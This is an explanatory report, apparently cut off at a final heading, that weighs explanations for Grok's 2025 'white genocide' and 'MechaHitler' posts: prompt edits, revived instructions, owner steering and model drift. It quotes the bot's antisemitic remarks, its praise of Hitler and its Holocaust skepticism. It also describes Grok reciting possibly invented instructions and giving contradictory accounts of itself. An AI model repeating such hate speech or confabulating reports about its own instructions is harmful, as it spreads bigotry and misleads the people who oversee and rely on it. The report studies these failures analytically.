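# Why Grok Posted About "White Genocide" and "MechaHitler" in 2025: The Competing Explanations

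## What Grok posted in May and July 2025, and how its replies are made

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded. (Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has since absorbed xAI and renamed it; this report uses the 2025 name.) People can talk to Grok privately in an app. Since March 2025, xAI has also run it as a public account, @grok, on Musk's social network X. Anyone on X can tag the account in a post, and Grok replies publicly in the same thread.

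Grok's public account caused two scandals in 2025. On 14 May it answered questions about baseball and television with paragraphs about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. On 8 July it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed the May posts to an unauthorized edit of the bot's instructions, without saying who made it, and the July posts to a code update that revived old instructions. Others thought that Musk was involved, or that the model had gone further than anyone at the company intended. The explanations differ on whether the cause lay in the written instructions or the trained model, and on who made the changes and with what approval.

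### 14 May 2025

"White genocide" is a conspiracy theory about the killing of white South Africans, especially farmers. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) found no evidence that South Africa had sponsored or organized such killings. A South African court had called the story "imagined" earlier that year. The subject was nevertheless in the news. On Monday 12 May, President Trump announced the arrival of a first group of Afrikaner refugees, and Musk, who is from South Africa, had been promoting the claim.

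That Wednesday the @grok bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about other things. One user asked how many times the television channel HBO had changed its name. The bot answered (twice since 2020) and then, with no transition, added a paragraph on farm attacks and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". Another user asked it to put a message from Pope Leo XIV "in Fortnite terms", referring to the video game. The bot wrote several sentences about squadmates and safe bases before turning to South Africa. Nolan and Smith (2025) reproduced both replies in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*. Madison365 reported a third reply, which kept up the pirate talk a user had requested while changing the subject. According to Quartz, when a user who had asked about the pitcher Max Scherzer's salary objected to the digression, the bot apologized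 and then returned to it.

Most of the quoted replies did not endorse the theory. The HBO answer stated the claim, said that courts had rejected it, and professed skepticism "of both narratives". The problem was mainly that Grok chose the wrong subject. A few replies were odder, including one that described white genocide as something "I'm instructed to accept as real". A model can repeat instructions in its input, but it can also make up a plausible reason for what it has just written, so such a remark may point to a real instruction but doesn't prove there was one.

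404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that the episode lasted "a few hours", and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives a similar length. The Daily Beast put the start a day earlier. Many of the replies had disappeared by late Wednesday afternoon, and nearly all by Thursday morning. Their number is uncertain. Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok goes on antisemitic spree* reports that the subject came up "in nearly every response", but NBC News counted a little over 20 cases in several days of the account's posts. In the same week, the bot wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

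### 8 July 2025

On Friday 4 July, before the second incident, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the weekend the company added instructions for the bot, including one that allowed it to make "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. Grok's replies changed at once. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* reported that the bot brought up "Jewish executives" when asked leading questions about who puts "subversive themes" into films. On Tuesday morning Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described users' complaints that Grok had begun to lean right. The reply about films came before Monday night's code update, which xAI later blamed for the incident.

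The worst exchanges came on Tuesday 8 July. Floods in Texas had just killed children at a Christian summer camp, and a troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called the victims "future fascists". Grok identified a woman in a video screenshot as Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children, and added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. The identification was wrong. What appears to be the same video was on TikTok as early as 2021, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

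Users asked the bot what it meant, and it explained the meme. One then asked which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with the supposed problem. The bot named Adolf Hitler, "no question", as the answer to "such vile anti-white hate". When asked why, it described the methods of the Holocaust, including camps. CBS News noted that the bot said several times that it had misidentified the woman and then resumed its antisemitic remarks, sometimes in the same conversation.

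In several other posts, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", a version of Hitler from the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. It later described the name as satire. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it to post more, and other users got it to write violent rape stories.

Besides its antisemitic posts in English, Grok insulted public figures in other languages. In Polish, it called Prime Minister Donald Tusk a traitor, with obscenities, in reply to prompts that Polskie Radio called provocative. It also insulted Tusk's main opponent, Jarosław Kaczyński, and the late Pope John Paul II, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*. Abuse of both party leaders is more consistent with a bot that matched the questioner's tone than with one that had a fixed political position. In Turkey, a pro-government channel reported that Grok had posted vulgarities about President Erdoğan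 and his late mother, according to the Associated Press's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025). A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content the next day, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

xAI dates the faulty update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and puts its life at 16 hours, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). That runs to about 6 p.m. on Tuesday in New York. Around that hour the bot called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", although Grok 3 was still in service and Grok 4 replaced it only on the Wednesday. Text replies stopped, the bot produced only images for a while, and then it stopped producing those too.

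xAI deleted many of the posts, so the public record of both days rests heavily on screenshots. Few people see a typical reply from the bot. In a sample from autumn 2025, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, found that half of its replies had 20 or fewer views after two days. Nobody outside the company can say how many similar answers went unnoticed.

### How the @grok bot makes a reply

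A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it by computing a likely next word, then the next, until the answer is complete. Engineers train it in two stages. In *pretraining*, they run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its internal numbers, or weights, until it predicts that text well. The data scientist Patrick Hall told NPR that toxic output from Grok did not surprise him because this material is unfiltered. In *post-training*, engineers train the model further on a narrower set of examples and ratings to shape its manner and values. The weights then stay fixed until the company installs a new version.

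Everything else reaches the model as text in its input. The *system prompt* is text the company writes and places before every conversation; the model is supposed to follow it but may not. In *retrieval*, software searches the web or X and adds what it finds to the input. Retrieval contributed to a fault in Grok 4, a new model, days after the July scandal. When users asked the model for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet, and the results included the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI described the fault in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison republished.

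Most requests to Grok are replies inside an existing thread, such as "@grok is this true?" under somebody else's post. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) put the share at about 80% in a sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. The bot therefore works from other people's words as well as the question. It doesn't answer every tag; Mei and colleagues put the response rate at 62%.

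Next, ordinary software assembles what the model will read. This software is called the *upstream code* because it runs before the model does. It fits the request, earlier posts in the thread and any search results into a template. xAI published a set of templates on 16 May 2025, and Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site, preserves the English text. The template for the X bot has one slot for the user's query and another for a "post analysis", so one step produced an analysis and the model then wrote the public reply from it. None of the four files in the set is labelled as the instructions for the analysis step.

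The company's instructions surround those slots. In the May version, the company set a limit of 750 characters and asked for balance and neutrality. It also told Grok, "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and said that the search results "are NOT your beliefs".

The model then writes each reply from scratch based on its input, so an apology in one post doesn't change the instructions for the next. This would explain why the bot kept apologizing and then posting similar content in both incidents. A filter may block the reply before it is posted. On the evening of 8 July, xAI said it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which implies such a check, though the company did not explain how it works. Replies that pass appear on X, where staff can still delete them.

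People can intervene at every one of these points, but not equally fast and not equally in the open. The speeds below are rough.

| Point in the chain | Who could change the result | How fast | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and thread | Any X user | Seconds | The posts themselves |
| Upstream code | xAI engineers | Minutes to hours | Nothing, unless xAI discloses it |
| Search results | xAI staff who choose the sources; anyone who publishes online | Minutes to days | The pages, but seldom which ones the bot read |
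| System prompt | xAI staff with access | Minutes | The new text, if xAI publishes it |
| Post-training | xAI's training staff | Days to months | New behaviour without its cause |
| Pretraining | xAI's training staff | Months | New behaviour without its cause |
| Filter | xAI engineers | Minutes to hours | Missing replies |
| Posted reply | xAI or X staff | Minutes | A gap, and any screenshots |

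The July events support the contrast between prompt and training. According to eWeek, xAI changed the system prompt several times between Sunday and Tuesday, and removed the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday. In a 12 July post that Maginative (2025) reproduced, Musk wrote that he had spent "several hours" trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model, meaning the product of pretraining. He hoped the next foundation model would solve the problem.

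The published prompts tell outsiders less than they seem to. Staff copied them by hand to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July posts had never appeared in the published history.

### The bot, the app and the API

Three products use the same family of models. The @grok bot replies publicly in short posts, based on the thread it is answering. The app, available on the web and on phones, holds a private conversation with one person. Its system prompt is separate from the bot's and much longer, and it covers memory of past chats and the user's style preferences. The API (application programming interface) lets outside developers send text to the model from their own software, with their own instructions. xAI keeps the prompts for the app and the bot in one folder on its GitHub page and those for the developers' tools in others.

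Because of these differences, comparing the products can help locate a fault. A fault in the weights that all three share should be able to appear in any of them, while a fault in the bot's template or upstream code should affect only the bot. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that users could still chat with Grok privately when xAI froze the public account on 8 July. That doesn't establish whether the private version also misbehaved, which is important for the diagnosis.

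### Four explanations

*Unauthorized edit* is xAI's explanation for May, that someone changed the system prompt without the review the company requires. *Revived instructions* is its explanation for July, that a code update brought old prompt lines back into use. *Owner steering* is the view that Musk caused the outputs, by ordering a change or by setting a direction that his staff followed. *Drift* is the view that the model generalized from its training or its context to behaviour nobody had asked for.

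The four explanations can be combined, because a deliberate push can have an unintended result. Musk might demand a less "politically correct" bot, an employee might write an instruction to make it so, and the model's replies might go much further than either of them wanted.

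## May 2025: xAI's account of an unauthorized employee edit

xAI explained the "white genocide" replies late on Thursday 15 May, after it had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer. The explanation was a short statement on X, which VentureBeat reproduced.

### What xAI said and left out

According to xAI, someone made an unauthorized change to the @grok bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated the company's "internal policies and core values". Whoever made it got around xAI's existing review process for prompt changes. The company said it had investigated thoroughly.

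xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, and to add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review. It also promised a 24-hour team to catch problem answers that automated systems missed. It published the first prompts the next day. The monitoring team, if it was working by July, did not stop Grok from posting antisemitic replies for much of a day that month.

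xAI did not name the person, print the text of the edit or give a motive. It did not even mention South Africa. Nor did it explain how the person got around the review, or when the company undid the change. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI had reversed it, but gave no time. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company was also silent on what had happened to the people responsible. VentureBeat thought that a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's protest and a failed experiment were all still possible.

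xAI did not explicitly say that an employee made the unauthorized edit. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* noted that the company strongly implied an insider was responsible without saying so. It mentioned employees only when promising to stop them from editing the prompt without review. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025) attributed the change to "an employee at xAI", and CTech blamed a "disgruntled employee". Grok itself blamed "some rogue employee" in a reply to a user. This is a reasonable guess, since few other people could have edited the prompt.

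### Why a prompt edit is a good explanation

A prompt edit fits how quickly the episode began and ended, because staff can make or undo one in minutes. One bad instruction can affect answers on unrelated subjects such as baseball, HBO and the pope at the same time, and removing it corrects them all.

Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, suspected a change to Grok's system prompt before xAI had offered an explanation. He told 404 Media that a subtler change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer than this one, which he thought someone had "clearly rolled out quickly and haphazardly".

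*Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized* (Foulds, Feldman and Pan, 2025) reports that independent researchers got similar replies by adding a few lines before users' questions. The lines told the model to always treat claims of white genocide as true and to cite chants like "Kill the Boer". A prompt could therefore have caused Grok's replies, but Foulds and his coauthors acknowledge that they don't know what the real prompt contained.

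The explanation was embarrassing for xAI, which is some reason to believe it. The company admitted that someone could rewrite a public bot's instructions without anyone else's approval. But blaming an unnamed employee was less damaging than blaming the company's owner would have been, since he had been promoting the same "white genocide" claim. The admission is therefore stronger evidence of the technical cause than of who was responsible.

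The timing mostly fits xAI's account. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, first documented the behaviour on Wednesday 14 May. The Daily Beast dates the first replies to Tuesday. If that is right, an edit made on Wednesday cannot have caused them.

### The February precedent

A similar incident had occurred in February 2025, soon after the release of Grok 3, when users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt telling the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's response. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. He said that an employee had added it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company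 for confirmation", and that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point".

Babuschkin's account makes xAI's explanation for May more believable. If he was right, a single employee could put a political instruction into the live prompt without being told to. An employee might have done the same in May, perhaps to please a boss who cared about the subject.

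But the precedent also makes xAI look worse, because the company's review failed to stop another unapproved edit after a public warning about the problem. The evidence was also better in February, when users could read the prompt and Babuschkin confirmed a line they had already found, whereas in May xAI described a text that it never released.

The Decoder reports that Grok's answers about Musk, Trump and misinformation stayed softer after xAI removed the February line from its prompt. In April tests, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training of the model. When someone called for openness about those controls too, Babuschkin replied, "Good point". So xAI could be telling the truth about a prompt edit without disclosing everything its staff had changed.

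### The instruction Grok recited

The closest thing to the text of the May edit came from Grok. Defector reported that Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, posted a screenshot in which Grok gave what it called "the verbatim instruction I received". Landymore quotes the passage in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*.

The instruction begins "When responding to queries" and tells Grok to accept the narrative of white genocide in South Africa as real. It also tells Grok to treat farm attacks and the "Kill the Boer" chant as racially motivated. Grok should acknowledge that the issue is complex, but make sure this perspective appears in its responses, "even if the query is unrelated".

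The instruction began "When responding to queries", so it applied to every question, including one about HBO. An instruction that began "When users ask about South Africa" would have applied only to questions on that subject. The broad opening alone might have done little harm, because a model can accept a claim and still have no reason to mention it in a reply about baseball. But the last clause required Grok to include the perspective in every response, even when it was irrelevant.

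The middle of the passage would explain the hedging. Grok's ordinary instructions asked for balance and skepticism. Combined with an order to raise white genocide and acknowledge its complexity, they could well have produced the paragraphs that users saw, with the claim, the song, the court ruling and a remark that the truth is complex.

The instruction Grok recited was to accept the theory as real, though, and most of its replies didn't treat it that way. One reply, about the baseball player Gunnar Henderson, ended with "no conclusive evidence of genocide per mainstream analyses", as quoted by 404 Media. If Grok recited the real text, it followed the order to raise the subject but largely ignored the order to accept the theory. This is possible. Mark Riedl, who directs Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, told 404 Media that models can react unpredictably when hidden instructions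 conflict with other instructions. But the real text may also have been milder than Grok's version.

The last clause is also odd because a propagandist would be unlikely to want the claim in answers about baseball, where it would obviously look planted. A careless author, or one who wanted the edit to be noticed, might have written it. Or Grok may have made it up, because an instruction that explained its off-topic replies would need a clause like it. The lines that Foulds and colleagues describe produced similar replies without such a clause, using only the word "always" and a direct order to cite chants.

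### Whether a model can report its own prompt

A model asked for its system prompt can sometimes copy it out exactly, but it can also write something that only looks like one. Both answers sound equally confident, and the reader can't tell them apart. Tufekci herself warned that Grok might have invented the passage.

Grok also wrote that the instruction had been in place since that Wednesday. Prompts do not normally record when they were edited, so the date probably came from another source or was a guess.

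Grok could easily have picked up the idea that xAI had tampered with it from X, where users were already discussing the possibility and the bot could read their posts. In a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW, Grok cited X users and news stories about its own behaviour, and concluded that they suggested "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data". It also named Musk's influence as the likely source, based on his public statements, and anyone who had read the news could have made the same inference.

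Grok's explanations also varied. According to Engadget, its response to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote white genocide. Its response to Nolan and Smith was that its creators had "explicitly directed" it to accept the narrative. After xAI published its statement, Grok's responses gave the rogue employee as the explanation. When a Rolling Stone writer asked whether that employee was Musk, Grok replied that this was doubtful because the boss "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". VentureBeat quotes the exchange, which has no value as evidence.

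The best corroboration would be several people getting the same words from Grok in separate conversations, before any version was public and preferably with the bot's search turned off. The existing accounts match more loosely. In one post, Grok mentioned an instruction to treat white genocide as fact and to see a racial motive in "Kill the Boer". The account it gave Nolan and Smith has the same two elements, and so does Tufekci's passage. The agreement is encouraging, but Grok could have picked up the wording of one version from X and repeated it in another.

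The stray post is the most useful of these because Landymore describes it as completely unprompted, so a leading question can't have produced it. xAI's statement is evidence that doesn't depend on the bot, since the company confirmed that an edit had directed Grok's answers on a political topic. Together these make it very likely that a real instruction about white genocide existed, and fairly likely that it included the two shared elements. The exact wording is much less certain, because the clause that would explain the most, "even if the query is unrelated", appears only in Tufekci's version.

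Colin Fraser, a data scientist who works on trust and safety at Meta, doubted that the recited words were real but thought they described what had "basically happened". In his view, the instruction went to a separate program that searches the web and X and then gives Grok a "Post Analysis". Grok had mentioned such an analysis in several replies. If Fraser was right, a user who extracted Grok's main prompt would have found nothing unusual there.

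His idea gained some support when xAI published its templates, because the one for the X bot has a slot for a post analysis. That confirms the analysis step exists, but not that anyone edited its instructions. xAI's phrase "the Grok response bot's prompt" more naturally refers to the prompt of the model that writes the replies, though it could also cover the instructions for the analysis step.

### Other technical explanations

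Paul Graham, a cofounder of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on X that the replies looked like "buggy behavior" from "a recently applied patch". UnHerd described a fuller version of this theory, in which a developer notices a rise in questions about white genocide and adds a component that presents the topic as controversial without dismissing it. In this version, the system then applies the component too literally and too often. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck also thought the answer looked "hard-coded" because it came up whatever the user asked, according to PC Gamer's *Someone flipped a switch on Elon Musk's Grok AI*.

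The patch theory explains the hedged tone better than the recited instruction does. It is also compatible with most of what xAI said, because the patch could have been a prompt edit that had broader effects than its author intended. The two accounts conflict over whether the edit was approved. Graham worried about companies that "editorialized on the fly", and a patch of that kind could have been normal, approved work, but xAI said this edit was unauthorized.

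David Harris, who lectures on AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley, raised the possibility of data poisoning, which would not have required an edit by anyone at xAI. In data poisoning, outsiders plant large amounts of text where a model will learn from it or read it, to change how the model behaves.

Poisoned training data fits the timing poorly. A wave of posts that week could not have changed the model's weights by Wednesday and changed them back by Thursday. Text planted earlier might have given the model a latent tendency to produce such replies, but something else would have had to trigger it and stop it within a day.

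Poisoned search results seem an unlikely cause, although they would work faster than poisoned training data and X was full of posts about South Africa at the time. A search for HBO's past names is unlikely to return posts about farm attacks. People also kept posting about South Africa after Grok's replies on the subject had stopped, and Musk made several more posts the next day, according to Platformer. Finally, xAI described a failure of its own review, though it would have had every reason to announce that outsiders were to blame if they had been.

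Riedl gave 404 Media two further possibilities besides the system prompt. One was *fine-tuning*, a short round of extra training on a small set of examples. If it goes wrong, the model can *over-fit*, applying a newly learned pattern far too widely. Over-fitting could make a model bring up white genocide in answers about baseball. The problem could also end quickly, because engineers can restore the previous version of a model. But an unapproved change of this kind would have taken a lot of work, because somebody would have had to prepare the examples, run the training and release the result.

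His other suggestion was a direct change to the concepts inside the model. "One doesn't do that by accident", Riedl said. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot made by finding the internal features that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and turning them up. According to Platformer, it advised people with $10 to spend to drive across the bridge and pay the toll.

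Golden Gate Claude fixated on one subject, as Grok did on 14 May, but it worked the bridge into its answers. Grok usually answered the question and then added a separate passage about South Africa, as if completing a second task. Amplifying a feature also adds no instruction to the model's input, so it would not explain why Grok wrote that it had been "instructed". A written instruction explains both the separate passages and Grok's statement. It is also much easier to add than amplifying a feature, and it is the cause xAI admitted to.

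### The Holocaust death toll

The prompt edit is a weaker explanation for what Grok wrote next. On Thursday 15 May, a user asked it, "How many Jews did Hitler kill?" According to CTech, Grok gave the figure of about six million that "mainstream sources" cite, then wrote that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" and suggested that numbers can be manipulated for political ends. PolitiFact classed the reply as Holocaust denial, though it noted that Grok also called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable".

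The next day, a user asked Grok why it had been skeptical. Grok's reply, quoted in Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial*, blamed "an unauthorized change to my programming on May 14". According to the reply, the change had made Grok question mainstream narratives, and xAI had corrected this by 15 May. The Independent quotes a version that again blames a rogue employee. Futurism found another answer that defended the original reply as "nuanced, not skeptical".

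Grok gave this explanation after xAI had published its statement, so it could have taken the explanation from there. The Decoder thought a side effect of the edit was possible but noted that xAI had not clarified whether there was a connection.

There are good reasons to doubt that the edit caused the Holocaust reply. On Wednesday, Grok brought up South Africa when nobody had asked, whereas the Holocaust reply answered the user's question. Nothing in the instruction that Tufekci obtained concerns the Holocaust or mainstream narratives in general. On Thursday, Nolan and Smith found that Grok was again calling white genocide a "widely debunked claim", so xAI had probably removed the edit by the time they asked. If the Holocaust reply came after the removal, the edit can't have caused it, but nobody outside xAI can settle the order without knowing when the removal happened.

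Grok's regular instructions are a simpler explanation of the Holocaust reply. The prompt that xAI published on 16 May as the proper version told the bot not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. On Thursday the bot had told Nolan and Smith that it was designed to be "skeptical of all narratives and to seek primary evidence". The reply uses the same vocabulary, referring to mainstream sources, skepticism and a lack of primary evidence. Grok could have written it without an unauthorized edit, by applying a general rule about distrusting authorities to one of the best-documented crimes in history.

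By 21 May, The Decoder found that Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources. xAI may have fixed something in the meantime, or the same prompt may only rarely have produced the skeptical reply.

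## July 2025: xAI's account of old instructions revived by a code update

xAI explained the July posts in far more detail than the May ones. It did so in a thread from the Grok account, which went up late on the night of Friday 11 July and which most reports date to the 12th. TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) took the thread to be an official company statement, not something the bot had written. This time xAI printed the instructions it held responsible, gave the hour of the change and described a test, so outsiders can check parts of the story.

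### The statement of 12 July

According to xAI, an update to code upstream of the @grok bot took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July and triggered an "unintended action" that added outdated instructions to the bot's prompt. For 16 hours, these instructions made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. xAI attributed the shutdown to "increased abusive usage", which puts some of the blame on users.

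The block has eleven lines. Several are harmless instructions not to post links, to reply in the language of the post and to admit when guessing. Others give Grok a character, with instructions to be "maximally based" (internet slang for holding unfashionable opinions without apology), to avoid obvious reactions and to mention any news event related to the post.

One line in the block, about not deferring blindly to mainstream authority or media, also appears in the May prompt quoted in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025). This overlap makes it more likely that the block was an old prompt, and it suggests how the accident could have happened. xAI published a complete rewrite of the bot's prompt on 6 July, one day before the faulty update, so its code may still have contained text the company had just stopped using.

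xAI said that it had deleted the block, reworked the system around it, and run the threads that had gone wrong through the repaired bot. It also added monitoring and new checks before release. Its usual procedure, as it described it, is to test each new model alone and then again when connected to the bot, against the range of people who use X. xAI did not say whether the 7 July update went through any of this. A procedure that starts with a new model could easily miss a change to the surrounding code.

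xAI stressed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is plausible if it means that staff changed the code but not the model's weights, and xAI supported it by saying that no other service using its models was affected. But the model must also have contributed to the result, because none of the eleven lines mentions Jews or Hitler. The lines asked for engaging, unapologetic replies, and the praise of Hitler came from the model and the posts it was reading.

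### How three lines could produce such replies

xAI blamed three of the eleven lines, which it called "operative". One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Post-training normally gives a chatbot a habit of softening or declining offensive requests, and this line gave the model a reason to do the opposite. It set no limit on the offence and did not require the offensive remark to be true.

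Another instruction was for Grok to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its answer. This is reasonable in a thread about baseball, but in a thread full of neo-Nazis it means reflecting their tone. xAI said that, as a result, Grok prioritized the earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

The remaining line began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and told Grok not to repeat what the original post already contained. The nearest examples of human writing are the other posts in the thread, which Grok might imitate. The rule against repetition could also make a reply more extreme. If a post hints at something about a Jewish surname, a bot that can't repeat the hint has to add to it, for example by stating it outright.

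These effects could build on each other, because Grok's own replies become part of the thread. Once it had written "every damn time" about the name Steinberg, the next question appeared below that reply, so some of the tone Grok was supposed to match was its own. *MechaHitler*, a video by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, suggests the same thing may have happened across the whole site. By Tuesday afternoon, the live posts Grok could read included many screenshots of its worst replies.

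The historian Angus Johnston thought this kind of explanation was "easily falsified". In a post that TechCrunch quotes, he wrote that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok introduced the antisemitism itself when nobody in the thread had posted anything bigoted, and that several users objected without effect. A bot that only copied the posts around it would not have started this, and it should have softened when people pushed back.

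Johnston's example is good evidence that tone-matching was not the whole cause. It is weaker evidence against the full block of instructions, because the line about giving offence applied in every thread. The line about news events, which xAI did not call operative, may also have contributed by leading Grok to bring the Texas floods into the Steinberg exchange. But neither line explains why Grok's offensive replies were antisemitic.

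### What the ablation can establish

xAI said that it found the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation is a test that removes one component at a time to see which one produces an effect. Here the procedure was presumably to take a thread that had gone wrong, give it to the model with all eleven lines, generate a number of replies and count the bad ones. The testers would then take out one line and repeat the process. If bad replies became much rarer, that line had contributed.

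Such a test, done well, is better evidence than an outsider's guess because it is an experiment on the real system. It can show that a line made a difference for a particular model, in particular threads, alongside the rest of the prompt. But the model stays the same throughout, so xAI would have had to try the same lines and threads on a different model to find out whether the model also mattered.

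xAI published its conclusion without the results. It gave no rates, so readers can't tell a line that raised the share of hateful replies from 1% to 40% from one that raised it from 1% to 2%. Nor did it give the number of replies it generated, which matters because a model answers the same input differently from one run to the next. Suppose a prompt produces a hateful reply once in a hundred times. A batch of 50 replies will then contain no hateful ones about 60% of the time, and the testers could wrongly conclude that the prompt was safe.

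Removing one line at a time can also mislead when lines have overlapping or combined effects. If either of two lines is enough to cause the bad behavior, removing just one changes nothing, so both appear harmless. If three lines cause harm only in combination, removing any one fixes the bot, so each appears harmful by itself. Eleven lines make 2,048 possible sets, too many to test thoroughly, but only 55 pairs. xAI did not say whether it had tested pairs, or whether any of its three lines caused harm alone.

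xAI's account also didn't specify the model version. Officially the bot was still running Grok 3, but Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* reports that Wyatt Walls, who probes language models as a hobby or a job, suggested it was already running Grok 4.

Walls's evidence was a reply about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that the bot wrote in the first person, as if it were Musk. Users later found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions, and Walls saw this as another sign that Grok identified with its owner. The evidence is thin, but xAI could have settled the question with a short statement.

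The largest gap in xAI's account is the possible role of the new prompt, which most observers suspected. On 8 July the old block was running alongside this prompt, which xAI had rewritten two days earlier. The company reported which lines of the old block caused the problem, but not whether it had also tried removing lines from the new prompt.

### The prompt edits xAI published

xAI published the rewritten prompt at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, an article in The Verge. Besides the permission to make "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, it told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Grok was also never to mention these instructions unless someone asked directly.

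Before 12 July, most commentators blamed the "politically incorrect" line. NPR traced Grok's behaviour to the weekend's edits, and Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* says that this line and the one about media bias probably both contributed. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how such systems respond. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* reports that Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, of the American Immigration Council, also suspected the line. xAI's staff may have suspected it too, because they removed the line from the published prompt on Tuesday night, hours after disabling the bot.

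Others doubted that such a mild sentence could have had so large an effect. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause. He would expect a company to prevent hateful replies through post-training, or with a separate program that detects them. Relying on one line of a prompt, he said, would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Read likewise noted that a prompt edit is generally not enough to change a chatbot's whole personality.

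The dates support the doubts about this particular line. If it went live when xAI published it, Grok used it for about 31 hours before the old block arrived. Grok's replies drew complaints in that time, but all the reported praise of Hitler came later. xAI also brought the line back. The Decoder found the permission in Grok 4's prompt after xAI had removed it from Grok 3's. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the prompts published after the apology also included it, with the added condition that claims rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

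MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that the "politically incorrect" line was still in Grok's instructions after xAI changed them. Grok did not go back to praising Hitler in the same way, so the line was probably not enough to cause the July posts by itself. But xAI's other changes may also have prevented a repeat. One new instruction let Grok ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer out of it. Another, added on 15 July, said that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI.

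The published line is easy to confuse with the revived one about offending "people who are politically correct", and The Decoder's article on the apology conflated them. The published line allowed Grok to make unpopular claims if it had evidence for them, while the revived line encouraged it to give offence without requiring evidence. xAI blamed only the revived line. This was also the more convenient choice, because that line had been restored by accident, while the published line was company policy, which xAI could then keep.

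### Testing the account against the dates

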